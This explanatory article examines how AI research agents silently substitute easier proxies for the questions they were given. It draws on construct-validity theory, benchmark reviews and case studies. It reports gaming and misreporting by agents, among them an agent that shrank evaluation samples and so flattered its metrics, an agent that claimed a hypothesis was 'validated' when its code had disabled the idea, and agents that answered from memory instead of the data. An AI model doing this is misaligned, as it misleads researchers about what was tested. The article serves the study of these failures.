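# Silent operationalization drift when AI agents turn vague research ideas into experiments

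## How an idea becomes a measurement, and where it can be swapped for an easier one

An AI research agent is a language model with tools, such as a code editor and a command line, that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results with little human help. A person may give it an idea in ordinary words, such as that a training method makes a model more robust or more honest. Before an experiment can test that idea, someone has to decide what to count, on which data and by what procedure, and the agent makes most of these decisions. Silent operationalization drift occurs when its decisions replace the original question with an easier one and the write-up does not disclose the change.

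Turning an idea into a measurement takes many decisions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent draws an idea from two published papers, another turns it into hypotheses with datasets, baselines and metrics, and a third writes a step-by-step plan. A coding agent carries out the plan and later writes the paper from an outline. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 runs from six pairings of a model with agent software. The median run contained 185 tool calls (single commands or file operations), and the longest contained 2,816. The full record of a run, with its reasoning, commands, code and outputs, is called its trajectory, and someone who reads only the finished paper sees very little of it.

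### Constructs and what stands in for them

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety in people is a construct, and so is honesty in a language model. In the paper's example of hunger, an experimenter can record the hours since an animal last ate, but a theorist who defines hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept those hours as equivalent to hunger, because two animals that fasted equally long may have burned different amounts of energy.

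Hours since feeding are a proxy, a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of the construct. The operationalization is the whole choice of data, procedure and metric that stands in for the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement supports conclusions about the construct.

For Cronbach and Meehl, the question of construct validity arises only when an investigator interprets a score. In their example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students are told they have failed an exam. An investigator who reports only this correlation has made no interpretation to dispute. Once the investigator writes that X measures proneness to anxiety, others can propose rival interpretations. X might measure academic ambition, in which case a financial threat should produce a different pattern of sweating. The investigator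 then looks for evidence that separates the two. X correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with vocational aims, which favours anxiety. The same holds for a research agent's metric. The agent can report a trivia score as a trivia score without raising the question of validity, but it needs evidence to claim that the score measures something else.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to machine learning. They describe a measurement model as a statistical link between an unobservable construct and observable properties. If income, *i*, is the proxy for socioeconomic status, *s*, the simplest model sets *s* = *i* and treats the recorded income, *î*, as free of error, so that *s* = *î*. This model implicitly assumes that income captures everything about status and that the record is right. Other models could use the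 same proxy differently, such as *i* = 4*s*², or *i* scattered randomly around *s*. Recorded income can also be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on a British benefits system that could count wages of £1,000 paid on March 30 and another £1,000 paid on April 29 as a single month's income of £2,000. They warn that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with its operationalization, which makes mismatches between the two hard to anticipate.

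Evaluations of language models have the same structure. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, treat the model as the test subject, its capability as the construct, the benchmark as the instrument and the researchers' claim as the inference. In the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, they found that 60% of studies used public benchmarks built from medical exams. These exams are a proxy for a human candidate's readiness to practise, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the same holds for a language model. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a trial of how AI access affects people's work may show that scores rose, but if its construct validity is weak, researchers cannot credibly claim that the skill in question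 improved.

### The chain from idea to claim

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the path to a measurement into four levels. It starts with a background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a word. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, called a systematized concept, then build measurement instruments from the definition and apply them to get measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers must first choose the groups and a definition, then list linguistic patterns that count, such as equating a group with an animal. They then decide who will annotate the text and how to add up the counts. Dividing the process this way separates two questions that people often confuse, whether the definition captures what they care about and whether the instrument captures the definition. Wallach and colleagues add that the choice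 of population and sample helps determine what a measurement means.

For an experiment that an agent both designs and runs, a finer division is useful. The table follows an invented example in which a researcher asks an agent, "Does this fine-tuning make the model more honest?" (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of data.)

| Link | Choice at this link | A choice that fits the idea | An easier replacement |
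|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | What the person wants to know | Does fine-tuning make the model more honest? | The same words |
| Construct | Which meaning of the word | Saying what it believes, even when a lie would pay | Saying what is correct |
| Hypothesis | Which difference to expect | The fine-tuned model lies less under pressure | The fine-tuned model gets more answers right |
| Data | Which situations, from which population | Dialogues in which lying pays | A ready-made set of trivia questions |
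| Method | Which procedure and comparison | Ask both models each question with and without pressure | Ask both models each question once |
| Metric | What to count | Share of answers under pressure that match the model's belief | Share of correct answers |
| Run | How much of the plan to execute, with which settings | Every dialogue, both models | A smaller sample, to save time |
| Claim | Which conclusion to write | "It lies less often when lying pays" | "It is more honest" |

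The last column is mostly a coherent experiment when read from top to bottom. Its code can be free of bugs, and its comparison between the two models can be fair. A reviewer who starts at the data and checks each link against the one above it may find nothing wrong before the claim, because the swap happened at the construct and everything below followed from it. Swaps further down are easier to spot for anyone with both the plan and the code. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, describes a swap at the run itself. An agent changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation", which happened to improve the metrics and gave its method an unfair advantage over the baselines.

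*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that a benchmark for "tool use" might cover only the part that is easy to score automatically, such as how often calls to an outside program succeed. Several raters can agree perfectly on such a score and still measure the wrong thing, so their agreement offers little protection against this substitution.

### The honesty example in numbers

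Suppose the agent in the invented example uses the easier column. Trivia accuracy rises from 60% to 75% after fine-tuning, and the agent reports that fine-tuning made the model more honest. A colleague then runs the dialogues in which the model benefits from lying, and counts an answer as truthful if it matches what the same model says when not under pressure. The share of truthful answers is 70% both before and after fine-tuning.

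With 1,000 independent questions and 1,000 independent dialogues for each model, the 95% margin of error on either change is about 4 percentage points. The 15-point trivia gain is well outside that margin. The dialogues show no detectable change, and a change of more than about 4 points in either direction would be surprising. The data therefore suggest that fine-tuning improved the model's trivia answers and had little or no effect on its truthfulness in this kind of dialogue. They do not show that the model became more honest. They also do not show that fine-tuning leaves honesty unchanged in general, because the dialogues may not cover, for instance, misleading by omission. Without the dialogues, the trivia results would leave open whether honesty had changed at all.

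A larger trivia set would not have helped, because inaccuracy and lying are different. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines them in terms of the truth *T*, the model's belief *B* and its statement *S*. A model is inaccurate when *B* ≠ *T*. It lies when *S* ≠ *B* and it intends the listener to believe *S*. Trivia questions give the model no reason to say anything other than *B*, so the score mostly reflects how often *B* matches *T*. A model can improve its score from 60% to 75% by learning facts while remaining just as ready to lie.

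Ren and colleagues argue that many benchmarks presented as measures of honesty actually measure accuracy. In their benchmark, they put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, then ask about the same fact neutrally to establish what it believes. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). An agent that measured accuracy to learn whether larger models are more honest would have wrongly concluded that these ones are.

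The proxy is sometimes less misleading. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of language models for government use in Dutch, found a weak positive trend between factuality and honesty across models. Yet GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14. A weak trend across many models is poor grounds for judging a single model, which is what the researcher in the example wanted to do.

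### What counts as silent drift

A change of operationalization is silent drift when it meets three conditions:

1. It alters what the experiment tests.
2. The new test is easier than the intended one.
3. The report does not disclose the change where a reader of the results would see it.

"Easier" can mean needing fewer resources to run or being harder to fail, and trivia questions are plausibly both. The audit rubric of Siow and colleagues includes a check on whether an experiment's purpose is to solve "the task itself, or an easier proxy". A comment in a configuration file does not disclose the swap to someone who reads the abstract and the results. None of the conditions requires an intention to deceive. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) describes how an agent can choose the comparison method or the division of the data after seeing the data, without falsifying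 anything, if the plan leaves that choice unstated.

An agent can depart from the research question and still disclose that it did. If it writes that it planned to use pressured dialogues, ran out of budget and used trivia questions instead, the reader can discount the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a review that found no evidence of an agent hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. This is encouraging about disclosure, but it leaves open whether the experiments tested what the researchers wanted to know.

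Several other behaviours resemble silent drift but need different remedies. One is legitimate adaptation, which keeps the test intact or stays within agreed limits. For example, if the planned dialogue set is unavailable, the agent uses another set built to the same specification and reports the change. Waks and Glocker propose fixing the permitted adaptations in advance, as part of an approved "study contract".

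A coding bug is a mistake in implementing the chosen measure. For example, a script might compare each answer given under pressure with the model's belief about the next question in the file, rather than the same question. The truthfulness score would be wrong, but the intended measure would be the same, and fixing the script would correct the score.

An agent fabricates a result when it reports one without a run to support it, for example by writing that 78% of pressured answers were truthful when it never ran the dialogues. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes this from misattribution, in which a real number appears under the wrong experiment, metric or run, as when the 75% from the trivia test appears in the column for dialogues. Misattribution is close to drift, since a trivia score under the heading "honesty" is also a real number with a false label.

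In evaluator gaming, the agent exploits the scorer without changing the test. For example, if the scorer counts any reply containing "I may be wrong" as truthful, the agent might train the model to open every reply with that phrase. Siow and colleagues distinguish cases by who sets the standard. They call it gaming when the agent exploits a fixed evaluator, and they treat redefining success as a matter of experiment design.

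Papers use different names for overlapping behaviours, including "implementation drift" (Trehan and Chopra) and "silent protocol mutation" (Waks and Glocker). Siow and colleagues use "experiment design gaming" for choices made before the results and "outcome-dependent design change" for changes made after them.

### Judging drift when the idea was vague

The first condition requires a definite test to depart from, and a loosely worded idea may not supply one. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault on others and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. Honesty can also be defined in more than one way, even within a single benchmark. Ren and colleagues score honesty as the share of cases without a lie, so an evasive answer doesn't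 lower the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it a score of 73.4%, but no model in their comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Either measure is defensible, but a researcher who thinks an honest model should state the truth rather than evade would prefer to count only the explicitly honest answers.

Human researchers diverge in the same way. In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), 15 teams independently designed studies to test the same five hypotheses, with more than 15,000 participants in total. For four of the five, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The teams' skill in designing materials explained practically none of the variation.

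AI agents also choose different measures for the same idea, even when they share data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents ten years of trading records for one exchange-traded fund and six hypotheses about market quality. To test the hypothesis about trading volume, some agents counted dollars and others counted shares, and this choice alone explained 95% of the variance in their estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points a year, but the span was at most 0.25 among agents that had made the same choice. For the hypothesis about market efficiency, switching between signed and absolute values of one statistic changed the median estimate from −0.6% to +1.6% a year. Gao and Xiao regard the competing measures as valid in the existing literature. Counting shares doesn't seem to be drift, since the agents weren't asked to count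 dollars.

One response is to fix the quantity that the study must estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* to give their AI analysts a common target. Even then, analyses that passed an AI auditor's validity check could still disagree on the direction of the effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis also differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking prompts. A list of acceptable methods is therefore only a partial safeguard, because an agent can choose whichever method on the list gives the desired result.

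We can judge drift only by comparing the experiment with a recorded intention, or with a range of tests that the person with the idea agrees to accept. The same trivia experiment is a substitution if the researcher meant candour and a faithful test if they meant factual reliability, and the finished paper may look identical in both cases. A reader without such a record can still ask whether the claim goes further than the measurement, which is the ordinary question of construct validity, but can't tell whether the agent changed the question. The record can be short. For example, "Any test in which the model has a reason to lie and we have checked what it believes" allows many designs, including that of Ren and colleagues, but rules out the trivia questions.

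## How well human researchers define what their benchmarks measure

Human researchers also record little about what they meant to measure, and benchmarks are a good place to see this. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Its purpose is to measure something, so its creators have good reason to explain what that is. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Their figures give a rough human baseline for comparison with agents.

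### What 445 benchmark papers explained

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened titles and abstracts, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers selected the final 445 from those. In a check on 50 hand-labelled papers, the automatic screen kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones.

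The reviewers filled in a questionnaire about each paper's phenomenon (their word for the construct), task, metric and claims. They recorded whether the paper defined its phenomenon, where the test items came from, how the authors scored the answers, and whether the authors argued that the benchmark was valid.

By their count, 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, though about half of those definitions were for concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 12.3% of cases, researchers took their items only from datasets that were easy to get, much as the agent does when it picks a ready-made trivia set.

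The reviewers almost always found a paper's claims consistent with the scope of its own definition (435 yes, 18 no). This check is lenient, because a paper that defines reasoning as solving arithmetic problems can pass it. The papers were weaker at showing that their tasks captured the definition.

The 78.2% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper defined its phenomenon. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and gave the same answer to this question for only 53.7% of them. Bean and colleagues measure agreement with a statistic that, for a yes/no question, equals 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share of matching answers. Random 50/50 answers would score about 0 and perfect agreement would score 1. The score for this question was 0.07, against an average of 0.52 over all 30 questions. Two people answering yes at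 random 78% of the time would have matched on about 66% of papers. If experts can't agree on whether a paper contains a definition, an auditor will sometimes struggle to tell whether an agent kept to one.

Two of the review's examples show how a benchmark can measure less than its label suggests. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that its creators present as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when readers extend the results to logical reasoning. Models also score markedly lower on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests some had seen the originals in training. The other example is a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The competition's problem-setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic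 easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review ends with a checklist that has eight headings. The authors recommend using it early in a benchmark's design and then publishing it as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item. The table applies the checklist to the invented case from the previous section, in which an agent tests honesty with trivia questions.

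| Heading | One thing it asks for | The trivia test of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | A precise, operational definition | Exposed, if the definition mentions belief |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Controls for unrelated abilities | Exposed, since knowledge drives the score |
| Build a representative dataset | Sampling that covers the task space | Could pass as a sample of trivia |
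| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Strengths and weaknesses of the original | Might pass with a short note |
| Prepare for contamination | Tests for items seen in training | Could pass |
| Use statistics to compare models | Sample size and uncertainty | Passes easily |
| Analyse errors | Whether failures reflect something else | Exposed, since most errors are gaps in knowledge |
| Justify construct validity | A rationale linking task and metric to the definition | Exposed, if anyone reads the rationale critically |

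The headings that reveal when an agent has replaced one concept with another take the most judgement to fill in. An agent that defines honesty as giving correct answers could complete the whole form without contradicting itself.

### Comparing a test with other tests

A researcher who doubts a test's label can also compare the test's results with those of other tests. Measures of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). Suppose researchers rank 40 models on four tests, three of them labeled "honesty". These correlations between the rankings are invented, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings).

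| | Pressured dialogues ("honesty") | Sales role-play ("honesty") | Trivia ("honesty") | Science exam ("knowledge") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressured dialogues | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Sales role-play | | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trivia | | | 1 | 0.85 |

Results from the dialogues and the role-play agree with each other and are only weakly related to results from the science exam. The trivia test fails on both counts, because it hardly agrees with the other honesty tests and ranks models in almost the same order as the science exam.

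Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, quantify this comparison. They take a test's average correlation with benchmarks for the suspected construct, ignoring signs, and subtract its average correlation with the other benchmarks that share its label. A positive result favours relabelling the test as a measure of the suspected construct. For the invented trivia test, the result is 0.85 − 0.125, or about 0.73.

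Researchers collected scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that separated models well enough and had no formatting problems. One was BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In a typical item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). That score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

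Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often correlated as strongly with each other as with benchmarks that shared their label. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, sometimes barely correlated. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted how similar two benchmarks were better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). An agent that replaces multiple-choice answers with free answers graded by a language model may therefore change what a benchmark measures, even if it keeps every question.

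Desai and colleagues do not treat a weak correlation as proof of a bad benchmark. Bias has several forms, and two valid tests may measure different ones. Strong correlations can also mislead, because a generally capable model tends to do well on many tests whatever they measure. The analysis does not correct for this effect.

### Estimating the capabilities behind the scores

A proposal for quantifying construct validity tries to deal with one source of that common effect, the size of the model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the factor model that psychologists use for human abilities:

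*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of one model's scores on several tests, and *f* is a shorter list of hidden capabilities. The loadings in *L* measure how much each test depends on each capability, and *e* is the error specific to each test, such as error from confusing wording. If two honesty tests are valid, both should load on the same capability, and a science exam should load on it less.

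Kearns's "structured capabilities model" accounts for size by replacing *f* with *w* log *n*, where *n* is the number of parameters (the values set in training) in the AI model being tested, and *w* is how fast each capability grows with size. Individual models can still deviate from the trend. Because a multiple-choice score *b* normally lies between the guessing rate *c* and 1, Kearns also transforms it to log[(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *b*)], up to a scale and a shift. With four options, *c* is 0.25, and the logarithm is 0 at a score of 0.625, halfway between guessing and perfection.

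The data covered 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor model, one dominant capability accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared and rose with model size. In the structured model, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant capability in the ordinary model was largely a stand-in for size.

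The results only partly support this. A version with transformed scores but no size term produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to explain most of the change. Adding size improved two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict scores on a task left out of the fitting. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main rival method. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it.

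The method also assumes that all questions within a task are equally hard and that the models on a public leaderboard are a sample from some wider population. The fitting procedure finds the factors without a prior theory, and the researcher names them afterwards based on which tasks load on them. All the tasks are multiple choice, and none concerns safety. Kearns gives a more informative description of these scores, but the evidence that the factors are distinct capabilities is still weak.

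An agent that tests one idea by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning gets only two rows of data, far too few for a correlation table. But Desai and colleagues have released their scores, so the agent or its supervisor could run a new test on some of the same models and see which existing benchmarks its scores correlate with.

### Changing the data given to an AI scientist

Many benchmarks for AI scientists give an agent a question and a dataset and compare its final answer with a fixed key. The score is meant to show that the agent can draw conclusions from data, but the agent may already know the answer. Zhang and Li (2026) tested for this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by changing the data.

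They used BAISBench, whose 193 discovery questions come from published studies of gene activity in single cells. A single statistic computed from the supplied data could settle 22 of them. Four of those had to go because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18. For each question Zhang and Li fixed the deciding statistic in advance, then prepared three altered versions of the files:

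- In the first, they shuffled the rows and renamed identifiers, which keeps the evidence intact.
- In the second, they withdrew the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- In the third, they reversed it, so that the data supported a different option.

One question asks which gene served as the marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The expected answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data for the withdrawn version, and swapped its values with those of PAX7, a muscle-related gene, for the reversed version. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 on the original data, but only three both reacted to the deletion and switched to PAX7 after the swap.

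A run counts toward "evidence-grounded accuracy" if it gives the right answer on the original data, changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The table gives percentages for the 18 questions. Biomni, a biomedical agent, ran on Sonnet 5 here.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
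|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni | 100 | not run | 67 | 39 |

Averaged over the three Claude models, accuracy was 95% with the data and 83% with no data, while evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Shuffling and renaming changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. Haiku was the least accurate but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it sometimes changed its answer after a deletion without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires the agent to say that something is missing, every agent's score fell to between 17% and 28%.

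The agents could often analyse the data when they could not recall an answer. Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data dropped from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. This is good evidence that recall had been interfering with analysis, though the codes also removed other hints that the names gave.

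Answering from recall instead of analysis resembles the swaps in the previous section, because the agent replaces the question of what these data show with the easier question of what biologists generally believe. After the evidence was gone, the Claude agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data could not determine the answer, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. In one run, Opus noted that PECAM1 was missing from the gene list but chose it as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this because it offered no way to decline. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents' credit for the original answer fell by more than half.

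The scoring did not reward agents for following the evidence. The benchmark still awarded 77% of its credit after the evidence was gone. With reversed data, a run that followed the evidence had only an 11% chance of outscoring one that did not, counting ties as half. This is expected from an exact-match scorer with an outdated key, but language-model judges that read the analysis as well as the answer did no better (12% for Claude and 10% for GPT). Instructing the judges that matching the key was not enough raised the figures to 83% and 73%, so a reviewer model can detect much of the problem when prompted to check for it.

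The agents may sometimes have been right to resist reversed data. The PECAM1 question asks which marker "was used", a historical fact that editing a file cannot change, and a biologist might well suspect mislabelled data. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals only slightly more often, 67% of the time. The sample is also small, at 18 questions from one benchmark. On four synthetic genetics problems, where recall helps little, the agents' answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other, but few answers were accurate.

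### What agents may have learned from this literature

Language models learn about research partly from published papers such as the 445 in the review. Research agents may plausibly pick up habits from these papers, including using the dataset everyone uses, naming a construct without defining it, and reporting a score without arguing for its validity. Trehan and Chopra report that agents fall back on defaults from training data. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not show where a particular measurement habit came from.

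Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that journals favour positive results and finished conclusions, so models trained on them learn from few failed attempts and little of the reasoning that led researchers to abandon a method. An agent trained this way might have learned which proxy is popular but not why some laboratories stopped trusting it. *The Denario project* (2025), which presents a system of research agents, raises the concern that such agents may favour work that agrees with their training literature.

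Bisht and colleagues also gave 12 models published papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. On papers about materials science, the average similarity between answers from different providers was 0.64, compared with 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. The models clearly converge, but the experiment compared hypotheses, not choices of data or metric, and it did not isolate the cause. It therefore did not test whether agents inherit measurement habits.

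*Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), a benchmark for experimental design, includes a prompt that tells agents to prioritise datasets widely used at top conferences. The prompt also requires the task to strictly match the research question, but popularity is much easier to check than fit. If an agent given this prompt picks a famous dataset that fits poorly, its instructions may explain the choice as much as its training does.

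A direct test would give agents the same loosely worded idea and two datasets, a famous one that fits the idea poorly and an obscure one that fits it well. Researchers could then vary the instructions and swap the datasets' names, much as Zhang and Li masked the genes. If agents chose the famous name whichever dataset carried it, and no instruction favoured popularity, learned habit would become the more likely explanation. Reproduction benchmarks can't easily test this, because the original paper already specifies the measure.

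Two newer projects come closer to testing how agents choose a measure. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) scores agents on choosing and developing measurement strategies within a budget. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents build benchmarks for other research agents, and a separate judge checks that each benchmark measures the claimed capability and "not an incidental proxy". The agents see the exact wording of this criterion before they submit, so they also learn what to argue to satisfy the judge. But it does make the expectation explicit, which nearly half of the papers in the human review did not do for their readers.

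## Four research attempts in which the planned method gave way to a simpler one

An agent can also start with a suitable method and abandon it when the work becomes difficult. Trehan and Chopra recorded this in a January 2026 case study of four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Three attempts failed, and a conference accepted the paper from the fourth.

They wanted to see how far language models could get with basic tools and little human help. Their pipeline had six agents, one each for ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluating the output, revising the project after failures and outlining the paper. All six used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the coding agent was Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. All the agents worked from a shared folder, so each could look up the original idea and the plan.

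| Attempt | Planned idea | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Players that adapt to an unfamiliar partner's signals in Hanabi, a cooperative card game | The code shrank to a prototype built on an outdated library | Failed during execution |
| Tree search | A planner that searches inside a learned model of an uncertain world | The coding agent replaced the search with a simpler method | Failed at evaluation |
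| Perceptual loss | A world model that learns what an image means instead of its pixels | Errors broke both the baseline and the new method | Failed at evaluation |
| Jailbreak detection | Spotting attacks on a model's safety training by how inconsistent its answers are | The detector failed, and the agents studied why | Accepted at Agents4Science 2025 |

### From tree search to actor-critic

A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment responds to actions, so that an agent can use the predictions to plan. In differentiable tree search, a planner uses a world model to explore branching sequences of actions. The training signal passes back through the search, so the model improves where accuracy matters most for planning.

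The existing method assumed a world without chance. The idea agent proposed combining it with STORM, a world model that represents chance, and training the planner and the model together. Its example was a grid of slippery ice beside a pit. A planner that averages over outcomes might walk along the edge, while one that accounts for the small risk of slipping should take a longer, safer path. An author of one of the source papers told Trehan and Chopra that this was a real gap, because few people had combined tree search with world models of this kind. The same author warned that the proposed method would take a lot of computation and be hard to debug.

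The method fell apart in four steps:

1. The coding agent simplified the rule for updating the model's internal state. It later called this "the critical failure", because the simplified rule was mathematically wrong and produced arrays of mismatched shapes.
2. The planner handled one state at a time, but the training loop sent it batches. This multiplied the work by the batch size, and training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour.
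3. The plan also set a search depth of 50,000, and the runs hit the time limits of the cloud service.
4. The coding agent rewrote the training script as an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out.

The agent wrote that the new script "preserved the project's core 'joint optimization' idea while being vastly more efficient". This is partly right, since some joint training survived. But the search was the part the outside expert found promising, and a good result from the new script would not have shown that tree search works in an uncertain world.

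The evaluation agent noticed the swap and called the name "Stochastic-DTS" (for differentiable tree search) a "misnomer" for "a simpler differentiable multi-shoot planner". It considered the rewrite pragmatic and technically sound but a significant deviation, and added, "This journey should be documented transparently." The swap changed what the experiment tested, but it was not silent, because the project's files recorded it. The attempt never produced a paper, so we don't know whether readers would have seen the warning.

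The experiment had another flaw that the rewrite did not cause. The test environment was FrozenLake, a small grid where the player must cross ice without falling into a hole. The new method and the baseline both had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, so neither could beat the other. The agents also used only one random seed. The test would have been just as uninformative if they had implemented the tree search faithfully, and an auditor who only compared the code with the plan would have missed the problem.

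### A broken baseline and a disconnected idea

World models often learn by reconstructing images pixel by pixel. For the second world-model attempt, the idea agent proposed SALVO, which would instead reconstruct a separate vision-language model's representation of each image. This was meant to help the world model capture meaning, such as whether a robot's pirouette looks graceful. A researcher who worked on one of the source papers had tried something similar early on and found that it could miss the fine detail needed for control.

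The plan was unsound before any code ran, because the baseline, Dreamer, has to collect new experience as it learns, and the plan supplied only a fixed set of data from random actions. The prompt also mentioned "modern ML practices", so the coding agent rewrote Dreamer in the PyTorch software library instead of the original's TensorFlow. Its first two attempts at one component produced images of 31 × 31 and 79 × 79 pixels instead of 64 × 64, so it switched to another way of enlarging them. The rewritten baseline also received zeros in place of rewards, so the part that estimates future rewards "had nothing to learn from", according to the log.

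A single PyTorch command, `.detach()`, then disabled the new idea. It stops the training signal from passing backwards through a value. The agent used it while processing images with CLIP, a vision-language model, so the program could still calculate the loss meant to train the world model's decoder, but the decoder could not learn from it.

The agent nevertheless reported, "Hypothesis successfully validated! SALVO agent matches baseline performance." The baseline was performing 95% below established benchmarks. Two systems that both learn from zero rewards may well perform alike, so the match was not evidence for the idea. A negative result from this setup would have been just as premature. The evaluation agent rated the implementation's fidelity "Low" and recommended a complete rewrite before retesting the hypothesis.

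Trehan and Chopra classify this as implementation drift, their term for retreating to simpler and more familiar solutions when the work gets difficult. They write that one baseline error set off "progressive simplification rather than root cause debugging". Their appendix supports that classification less well here than for the tree search. It documents the rewrite, the change in image enlargement and several bugs, but no message in which the agent chose an easier experiment. The experiment still had not tested the idea that was reported as a success, but ordinary debugging could have fixed the detached signal.

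In the card-game attempt, the model was more open about simplifying. In one run, it noted that the code was "not expected to reach impressive Hanabi scores in this short reference prototype". In another, it called its work a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation of the plan", meaning a bare minimum version. Someone reading a results table would not see these notes. The researchers had told the model to put the whole implementation in one file, which may have encouraged the shortcut.

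### Possible causes

Trehan and Chopra observed that the tree-search training timed out and the coding agent then rewrote the method. They infer that the agent mistook slowness for an error. The order of events is consistent with this, but the agent did face a time limit, and switching to a faster method might have been a sensible response. Running the same plan with and without the limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

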